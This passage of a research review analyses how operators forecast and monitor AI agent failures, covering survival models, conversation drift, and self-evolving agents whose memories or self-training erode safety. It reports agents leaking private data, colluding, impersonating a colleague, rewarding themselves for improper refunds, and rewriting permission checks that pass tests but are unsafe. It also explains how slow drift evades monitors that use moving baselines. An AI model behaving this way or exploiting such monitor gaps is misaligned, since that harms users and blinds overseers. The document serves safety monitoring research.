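These results are odd for a health indicator, because an agent that has done nothing risky has almost the same expected life as one at the critical level, and the mild level is the most dangerous. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that agents reached the mild level mostly in communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, but reached the critical level in every kind of task. Because the combined matrix mixes very different tasks, Dhodapkar and Pishori also fitted a separate matrix for each of four kinds of task.

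### Does every agent eventually violate?

Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude from the combined matrix that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation, with probability 1. This follows because their chain has no state for a finished task, so the model counts an agent that has completed its report and stopped as still working. If the chance of a violation at each step never falls below some positive number, a violation is certain over endless steps. A chance of one in 10,000 per step would lead to the same conclusion, with a mean wait of 10,000 steps.

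*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the same mathematics with two absorbing states, success and failure. Suppose an agent at the critical level has the same 7% chance of a violation at each step, but also a 10% chance of finishing its task. Otherwise it stays at that level (83%). Runs then last about six steps on average (1/0.17), and the share that eventually end in a violation falls from 100% to 41% (7/17). The chance of a violation within five steps falls from 30% to 25%.

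Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and they base their monitor on the risk over the next five steps. A Markov chain assumes that the current level contains all the useful information about the next one. They tested this assumption and found that it failed, because also using the previous level raised prediction accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends rejecting a chain when a model with a longer memory fits clearly better, and then splitting the data or redefining the states. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the simpler chain because a monitor with the longer memory caught exactly the same share of violations.

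### What the monitor learned beyond the type of task

The monitor looks up the five-step risk for the agent's current level and type of task, and raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold. On 72 test traces, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe traces. An AI judge that assessed each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe traces. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

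The violation rates suggest a simpler explanation for the monitor's success:

| Type of task | Traces | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |

The test set was a fifth of the traces, chosen to keep the same mix of task types and violations. It should therefore contain 20 communication traces that all ended in a violation, 20 data-handling traces, 16 of which did, and 32 technical traces, two of which did. These add up to the 38 violations and 34 safe traces that Dhodapkar and Pishori report.

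A rule that raised an alarm at the first step of every communication or data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe traces (11.8%). These are exactly the monitor's scores, and the rule's warnings would come earlier. The reported detection figures therefore provide no evidence that watching the agent's steps helped to tell dangerous runs from safe ones. The steps may still help an operator decide when to intervene in a task already known to be risky.

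The labels probably exaggerate the differences between tasks. The labelling software recorded that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but did not check what the email contained. An agent that removed every customer's name before sending its summary could still be counted as having leaked data. If a task requires sending out a summary of internal records, completing it may be enough to be labelled a violation.

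Many other tests of failure prediction have the same weakness. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. The example uses a predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones makes 100 pairs, of which the predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and gets one wrong. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.90, although it cannot distinguish between runs of the same task.

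They then analysed 80,036 runs of a coding agent built on three Llama-3 models. The last column compares only runs of the same task by the same model:

| What the predictor used | AUC, all runs | AUC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Past failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

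With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task score stayed at chance even after 20 turns. Across 17 models in a third collection, stronger models' failures were generally harder to predict. Reading the internal activations of two open models early in their runs helped little, with average scores of about 0.51.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget. On one collection, stopping runs that looked likely to fail became worthwhile only once the same-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold applies when the goal is to save money. A safety team might accept many more false alarms to prevent a leak, but with an AUC of 0.52 it would be stopping runs almost at random.

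### Clues that agents ignore

Failed runs often contain an early sign of trouble that can be found afterwards. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 complete records of failed runs by teams of AI agents and find where each first went wrong. The median fault appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was about two thirds of the run. In 72% of runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

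They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Most of these runs therefore had a warning interval, but Claude was looking for faults only in runs that had failed. Successful runs may also contain many ignored contradictions, and without checking those runs, nobody can estimate how often an alarm based on such signs would be false.

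Agents are also poor at predicting whether they will succeed. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, whether they could still finish within their budget. In runs that ended in failure, they answered yes more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth.

Separate monitors can do better. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one on runs labelled only as successes or failures. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. In one example, it raised an alarm at step 13 of a run that failed at step 20. When trained to look further ahead, it raised alarms earlier but sometimes caught fewer failures. These scores combine runs of different tasks, so they may partly reflect how hard each task was.

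### When survival so far tells you nothing

Some failures may give no warning because they are equally likely at every step. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next step, given survival so far, the hazard. If it has a constant value $p$, the chance of surviving $t$ more steps after already surviving $s$ is

$$P(T > s + t \mid T > s) = \frac{(1-p)^{s+t}}{(1-p)^s} = (1-p)^t$$

The result does not depend on $s$, the time already elapsed. An agent that has spent ten steps at Dhodapkar and Pishori's critical level has the same expected remaining life, about 14 steps, as one that has just reached it. An operator can use the hazard to plan for the average run, but the time an agent has already spent at that level gives no reason to intervene at one step rather than another.

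Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that an AI agent's chance of failing is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured each task by how long it takes a person. If the chance of failing per minute is constant, every agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks.

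The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life was 59 minutes, which predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. The reason was a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time $t$ is

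$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, rises as in a part that wears out when $k$ is larger, and falls when $k$ is smaller. Every AI model had a $k$ below 1, typically about 0.6, while the figure for people was 0.37. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, the difference looks like this:

| | Constant hazard | $k = 0.6$ |
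|---|---|---|
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Chance of surviving another hour after one hour | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of surviving another hour after four hours | 50% | 80% |

The figures for 99% success are very uncertain. Ord notes that another curve fits the data about equally well and gives a limit 20 times longer.

If the hazard really falls during a run, agents that have run longer are less likely to fail at the next step, whereas parts that wear out become more likely to fail with age. Replacing every agent after a fixed number of steps would then remove the most reliable ones. But METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and do not follow individual runs minute by minute. A falling hazard can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025.

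Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 20%. The average risk per step starts at 10.5%. After ten steps, 90% of the easy runs but only 11% of the hard ones are still going, so the average among survivors has fallen to 3%, even though the risk within each run hasn't changed. Surviving ten steps is good evidence that the task was easy, which an operator might have known from the start.

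### Survival curves for conversations

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) follows individual runs step by step. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, a model could wait or take the smaller reward and end the run. In about 82% of 84,540 runs across eight models, the model waited to the end.

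The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, was highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B. An operator therefore could not safely apply one model's survival curve to another. A system prompt telling a model to act as a child multiplied the odds of failure at each step by 8.65 compared with one telling it to act as an adult. The test is artificial, since taking a marshmallow early does no harm, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the model and its instructions.

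*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied a more realistic failure, in which a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. The researchers asked nine models 700 academic questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer and challenged the model up to eight times in each. Some challenges were misleading, some were rude and some claimed that experts disagreed. The researchers counted the first wrong answer as the failure and treated conversations that stayed correct for all eight turns as censored.

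Their monitor estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. If $\hat S(t)$ is the predicted chance of surviving beyond turn $t$, that risk is

$$1 - \frac{\hat S(t+2)}{\hat S(t)}$$

For example, if a conversation had an 80% chance of surviving to turn 3 and a 60% chance of surviving to turn 5, its risk at turn 3 is 1 − 0.6/0.8, or 25%. The monitor raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 failing test conversations, with a median warning of two turns. It also raised an alarm in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed correct.

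This is better evidence of advance warning than the SafetyDrift result, because an alarm that tracked only changes in prompt wording caught 62% of failures with a 32% false-alarm rate. Some of the monitor's skill probably still came from facts known before the conversation started, since it used the model's identity and the question's subject and difficulty.

Li and colleagues' main finding on drift is less secure. They measured how much the meaning of the user's messages changed from one turn to the next and found that abrupt changes greatly increased the hazard. A large total change over the conversation seemed to protect the model, which they interpret as adaptation. But the total grows as a conversation continues, so long survival may explain the large total rather than the reverse. Both measures also describe the user's messages, and the researchers wrote the users' challenges themselves.

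*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a similar survival model for working agents, whose inputs include the consistency of the agents' answers and trends in their response times. Its curves illustrate a hypothesis and do not come from measured failures.

### A hundred turns without a warning

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) tested whether common measures of answer quality give warning before a long conversation fails. Each conversation had 100 turns. In one, the user reported deliveries to several warehouses, moved stock between them and corrected earlier figures, asking a question at every turn, such as how many crates were in warehouse B. Others involved budgets, laboratory containers and project milestones. A separate program calculated the right answer to each question.

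Longer conversations often contain harder questions, so falling accuracy might reflect the questions rather than the model. Şenol therefore set the difficulty separately for each model and kept it the same throughout some of the conversations. In a comparison condition, the model saw a correct summary of the current figures instead of the conversation so far. Three models each completed 30 conversations in both conditions:

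| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100 with correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Accuracy fell sharply even in conversations whose questions stayed easy, but the quality measures barely reflected the drop. For GPT-4o-mini, the model on which Şenol had the most complete data, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Coherence, which measures how rarely one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Stability, the similarity between repeated replies to the same question, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

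A model with a wrong figure for warehouse B can reason from it without contradicting itself, and tends to repeat the same mistake when asked again. An operator watching measures of consistency would have seen the model appear steadier while most of its answers were wrong.

Şenol asked three things of the possible warning signals:

1. Could they give warning of the initial collapse? Accuracy had already fallen by turn 20, before any detector could establish a healthy baseline within the conversation.
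2. Could they detect a later change? Şenol gave the models correct summaries to prevent the collapse, then made the questions harder partway through. A CUSUM on accuracy itself caught 6 of 18 changes within 33 turns for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence caught 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations whose difficulty had not changed.
3. Did any signal raise an alarm before accuracy did, in more than one model? In a revised test, coherence came first in 3 of 5 conversations where both raised an alarm for GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 for Llama and 1 of 7 for Gemma.

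No signal passed any of these tests. The original monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first planned change came at turn 34. The revised version removed this limit, but coherence still detected only 5 to 8 of the 18 changes for each model.

### How little one conversation can reveal

Şenol argues that a single conversation often contains too little data to detect a change. Suppose a monitor averages the last $W$ answers in each of $m$ conversations. If accuracy falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the smallest drop it can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single check, is roughly

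$$\delta = \frac{1.645\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of one answer's score before and after the drop. For one conversation with an accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 answers, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points. With six conversations it is 10 points, and with 18 it is 5. Checking at every turn makes false alarms more likely and so requires a stricter limit. In simulations of the detectors actually used, one conversation was enough only for drops of about 50 points, whereas the planned changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30.

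This explains why the detectors missed the planned changes. But the initial collapse was about 50 points, and lack of data was a smaller obstacle there than the lack of a healthy baseline. A real product would also have nobody who knows the right answers, which is a bigger obstacle than lack of data too. More conversations would not make stability a good warning signal either, because it moved in the direction that would normally be reassuring.

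If 18 warehouse conversations all decline at about the same turn, their average will show the decline. The operator then knows that such conversations tend to fail by turn 20, but not which of today's conversations has already gone wrong.

A constant risk of error on each turn could produce both results. Suppose every turn carries a 10% chance that the model will record a wrong figure and never correct it. After five turns, 59% of conversations still have correct figures, and after 20 turns only 12% do. The overall decline is easy to forecast, although no single conversation gives any warning of its error. Şenol's experiment does not establish this mechanism, because the correct summary both removed the model's earlier mistakes and shortened the text it had to read.

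A smaller experiment in the same paper separated these effects somewhat better. Şenol revealed 48 mathematics problems piece by piece, with and without the model's earlier replies in view. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% without its replies and 69% with them, so a model's own earlier text can cause some of the drop in accuracy even in short conversations.

For tasks like these, a fixed age limit makes more sense than it did for most aircraft parts. An operator could test a sample of conversations with known answers, find the turn at which accuracy usually becomes unacceptable, and restart every conversation from a checked summary before then. Where software can keep the figures, it is better still to have it supply them to the model at every turn. The limit for GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, would be a poor guide to current models. Şenol could not include the newer Gemma 4 31B because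 it answered too many of the hardest questions correctly for the test to be informative.

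## Agents that keep learning after release

Many newer agents store notes on past tasks, write their own tools or retrain themselves on their own work, so one task can change how they handle the next. Restarting a conversation does not clear mistakes that an agent has saved in these ways. Developers call such agents self-evolving and want the changes, which usually make the agents better at their work but may also make them less safe.

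### Four routes of change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied four ways in which an agent can change:

- Further training. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results, without any outside data.
- Memory. The agent writes down lessons from past tasks and reads them before new ones.
- Workflow. A program searches for the best sequence of steps, such as drafting, reviewing and combining answers.
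- Tools. The agent writes small programs and reuses them, or adopts programs it finds online.

For the first three, they compared the agents' safety before and after:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, small coding model) | Malicious coding requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights (same model) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% |
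| Weights (an agent that operates a computer) | Risky tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory (agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow (agents built on Qwen2.5-72B) | Malicious coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result is the most striking because the model refused almost every harmful request at first and its weights never changed. It had only spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising what worked. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, a smaller change than the fall in refusals. The remaining quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so the refusal rate alone overstates the added danger.

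The workflow search selected a harmless-looking design that generates three answers and picks the best. But when someone asks for malware, the most detailed answer is often the most harmful, and the selection step tended to choose it.

For tools, Shao and colleagues measured how often agents acted unsafely, not whether safety declined. Across eight models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average. Of six models offered software with hidden malicious code, even the most careful rejected only 7.3% of it.

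### Steady, sudden or levelling off

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero, a self-training method, for 200 steps, tested the models every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed models from three families for 500 steps. Their refusal rates started at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and then levelled off at around 70–75%. A straight line through the first 200 steps would have predicted about 54% by step 500, so extrapolating from even a gradual decline can give a poor forecast.

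Memory can have a similar effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of harmless tasks only, such as browsing websites or doing chores in a simulated house. They tested safety every 10 or 20 steps as the memories accumulated. Harmful behaviour rose sharply at first, then stayed high. On 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 37% to 51% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. Claude's increase of five tasks could be chance, but when the researchers supplied a fixed set of memories instead, all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks.

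In a longer run of more than 800 steps, one model's rate rose only from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence of continuing decline, but a three-point change on 657 test cases could be partly due to chance.

The researchers attribute the decline to the memories, which describe how to finish tasks but never when to stop. To rule out prompt length as the cause, they removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. GPT-4o's rate returned to 38%, almost exactly where it had started. The decline did not reverse by itself, but removing the memories reversed it.

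A single memory can also cause a sudden failure. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds please customers. This was a single run with few test requests, but the mechanism is clear. Nothing in the first 50 rounds would have helped anyone forecast when the collapse would happen.

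Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that such breaks are typical. In their account, an agent follows its trained rules until experience shows that breaking them pays, and then changes abruptly and persistently. Their first experiment used a model trained to use a coding tool for mathematics. It received up to five easy problems, on which skipping the tool saved money, and then hard ones on which the tool helped:

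| Easy problems first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used on hard problems | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Hard problems solved | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

Tool use declines quickly, but the pattern does not look like a tipping point, because the largest drop came after the first easy problem and most later drops were smaller. Using a tool less often is also a poor measure of whether an agent is becoming dangerous.

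Their second experiment, with groups of agents, fits the idea better. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' money grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Collusion spread over three rounds when it took only two or four agents to succeed, and died out when it took six or eight. With a threshold of four, alignment training had cut initial collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%. If each agent independently colludes 35.7% of the time, at least four of the eight will do so in 31% of groups, but at least six in only 3%. Luck in the first round may therefore decide whether collusion spreads or dies out in a group. The initial collusion rates match 43 and 20 out of 56 decisions, or only seven groups of eight, so the exact rates are uncertain.

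Learning from experience can also make an agent safer. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent whose memory records hazards and when to deal with them. Tested on the same 90 tasks after every 20 training episodes, the agent steadily completed more of them safely. Whether learning makes an agent more or less safe probably depends on which outcomes are recorded in its memory as successes.

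### A baseline that moves

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent losing 1% of its remaining safety compliance with each update will have lost about 40% after 50 updates. Comparing each version with the original release would reveal the loss. But a self-evolving agent is supposed to change, so this comparison will also trigger an alarm after every large intended improvement and keep triggering it for later versions.

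The obvious answer is to let the baseline follow the agent. Suppose the indicator is the percentage of harmful test requests that the agent carries out, and $x_t$ is its value in week $t$. After each reading, the baseline $b$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards it:

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + \lambda\,(x_t - b_{t-1})$$

The alarm depends on the gap between the new reading and the previous baseline, $g_t = x_t - b_{t-1}$. If behaviour worsens by $\delta$ every week, then

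$$g_t = (1-\lambda)\,g_{t-1} + \delta$$

The gap $g$ stops growing when the amount the baseline catches up each week, $\lambda g$, equals the amount the behaviour worsens, $\delta$. The gap therefore settles at $\delta/\lambda$.

With $\delta = 0.05$ points a week, $\lambda = 0.1$ and no noise, the gap settles at 0.5 points:

| Week | Total loss (gap from a fixed baseline) | Gap from the moving baseline |
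|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| 52 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 104 | 5.2 | 0.50 |

If the alarm limit is 1.5 points, the agent's drop from a fixed baseline exceeds it at about week 30. Its drop from the moving baseline never exceeds the limit, although the agent loses 5.2 points in two years. The moving baseline would trigger an alarm only if behaviour worsened by more than 0.15 points a week.

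A slower baseline can detect the drift, but it takes longer to adjust to intended changes. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the gap would eventually reach 2.5 points, and the alarm would sound in week 46. But if the company deliberately changed the agent and this moved the indicator by 4 points, the alarm would continue for about 49 weeks, compared with ten weeks when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

The same arithmetic applies to a sudden harmful change. If the 4 points were a real decline, the faster baseline would raise an alarm for ten weeks and then stop, because the baseline would have adjusted to the worse behaviour. An operator could easily mistake the end of the alarm for a recovery. The betting monitor for clinical notes avoids this by keeping its calibration notes fixed, but it would therefore also keep flagging intended improvements.

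### Control charts for groups of agents

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested both kinds of baseline on agents that learn from one another. A control chart is a plot with alarm limits, usually set two or three standard deviations on either side of the mean.

The simulation had five agents, each with its own store of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers. The other ten, such as whether a share price had risen, had answers that changed occasionally. In each round, every agent asked another agent five questions and saved the useful replies.

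To reduce all this to one line on a chart, Helm and colleagues took three steps:

1. They put the same questions to every agent at each point in time and converted the answers into embeddings, as in the monitoring of clinical notes.
2. They measured how much the answers differed between agents and between times, and used this to place each agent on a map where similar behaviour lies close together.
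3. They compared the whole group's positions at different times and summarised each moment as a single number.

The first limits were based on rounds 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the readings drifted below the lower limit and the chart raised repeated false alarms. When the limits were instead recalculated at every round from the previous 200 rounds, the readings mostly stayed inside them.

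The moving limits worked less well when one agent began to give useless answers. The chart clearly detected an abrupt change, but a sufficiently slow one could pass as normal learning while the other agents' accuracy declined. Helm and colleagues prove that this weakness exists under certain assumptions. One is that readings are independent when nothing is wrong, which is not true in their own simulation. They add that a CUSUM does not solve the problem, because a running sum with a recent baseline also stops reflecting old changes, and one with a fixed baseline accumulates the changes caused by legitimate learning.

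Limits calculated from recent readings have another flaw, which also affects innocent drift. A steady trend spreads out the readings in the window, which widens the limits. If the readings follow a straight line without noise, each new one lies about 1.7 standard deviations from the window's mean, however steep the line is, so it stays inside even a two-standard-deviation limit. Engineers can reduce this problem by estimating the normal scatter from a stable period and updating only the mean.

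Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every harmful drift. That is plausible for monitors like theirs, which measure only how much behaviour has changed. But operators often know more, such as which answers should stay the same. In the simulation, learning should not have made the agents worse at the 40 questions with permanent answers. A monitor with a fixed minimum accuracy for those questions would accept the learning and could still detect a slow decline.

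Their method also cannot yet monitor live, because it calculates the map from all rounds, including later ones. Using it live would require a fixed reference period, and the map would be unreliable if something were already wrong during that period.

### Fixed limits on a few measures

A company can keep a fixed baseline for the few measures that learning should never worsen, such as how often the agent leaks private data or complies with requests for malware. It can let the baseline move for everything else, such as answer length, tone or choice of tools.

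*SafeAnchor* (2026) checks the safety of a model that developers repeatedly fine-tune for new fields. After each round of fine-tuning, the developer sends the model 200 harmful requests and compares its refusal rate with the original model's. If the rate has fallen by more than a fixed fraction, the developer runs 200 steps of repair training. Doubling the repair to 400 steps raised safety by only another 0.2 points and lowered performance in the new field by 0.4 points.

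Tests of this size cannot detect small losses. With a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error on 200 independent requests is about 2 points, larger than the 1.5-point limit in the example above. The test would need about 3,600 requests for that limit to equal three standard errors. Somebody also has to reset the limit whenever the company deliberately changes what the agent should refuse, and a careless reset can hide a real decline.

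Testing every update before release also slows down useful ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests strict checks for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

### Keeping the original for comparison

Old test results can mislead even when the agent has not changed since the tests. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permissions, mostly to make them cheaper to run. The original program checked permission before every protected action. One rewritten version, which passed every test and was cheaper to run, stored the result and checked again only when the user's access token changed.

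The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing the token. Under the new rules, 22 of the 24 programs rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, while the original still worked correctly in every case.

Running the original release alongside the current one helps the company find the cause of a failure. If only the current version fails a new test, its accumulated changes are the likely cause. If both fail, the test or the surrounding conditions have probably changed. The company has to keep the old version working and pay to run every test twice.

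Finding a failure does not stop it, however. In a second experiment with 48 histories of rewriting, software chose which program to run based on the programs' recorded scores. In 22 histories it kept an unsafe program, although the archive contained a correct one. After Zhang and colleagues had the programs retested, the software chose one that passed the original tests in all 48 histories. Five of the 48 chosen programs still failed independent tests, and three of those five were unsafe.

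They also compared two responses to cases where the current program and all its proposed replacements fail. A common rule is to reject the replacements and keep the current program, but this leaves an unsafe program running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 such cases.

### Resets and what they cost

Clearing an agent's memory is like restarting ageing software, but the operator has to clear the right part. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save the procedure as the standard method. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the leaking script again.

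Mao and colleagues cleared the conversation and files after every task but kept the skills the agent had saved. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in a new session of harmless tasks. Nine of the 21 tasks in each test were malicious, so these results are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

Mao and colleagues checked each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent used it, and removed only the unsafe steps. Deleting all the skills would also remove the harm, but the agent would lose everything useful it had learned. For one agent, the checks cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also made the agent less useful in them. A gentler version, which tested whether repaired skills still worked, kept usefulness within 1.3 points and cut harm by 16.0 points instead of 17.3. Even so, *Connecting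 the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists removing corrupted memories without destroying useful learning as an open problem.

Milder measures tend to recover only part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Filling the memory with examples of refusals also helps, but Zhao and colleagues found that the agent then refuses more harmless tasks. In one Absolute Zero model, which had retrained itself, a short round of safety training raised the rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. Restoring the old weights would recover the rest but discard the new skills.

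How often to clear an agent's memory depends on whether its behaviour worsens evenly or mostly at the start. Suppose its rate of harmful behaviour can rise 12 points above the starting level. If the rise is even over 100 tasks, clearing the memory every 20 tasks keeps the average excess at 1.2 points. If the rise is steep at first, with 63% of it coming within 20 tasks, the same schedule leaves an average excess of 4.4 points. Regular resets therefore work less well for the early, sharp declines that Zhao and colleagues observed, and the agent has to relearn its job after each one.

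After a sudden failure like the refunds, the operator may not need a full reset if it has kept dated copies of the agent's memory and can restore one from before the agent learned the bad lesson. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself, marking versions known to be safe and testing that rollback works.

However, a version that was safe last year may not be safe now. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, points out that fixed systems also degrade as the world changes. In the simulation by Helm and colleagues, agents that never replaced an old answer were soon right on only about 20% of the questions whose answers changed, no better than chance.

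Zhang and colleagues therefore test each older version under current rules before restoring it, and pause the agent if none passes. In their main experiment, the final programs were fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the original, excluding the cost of the tests.
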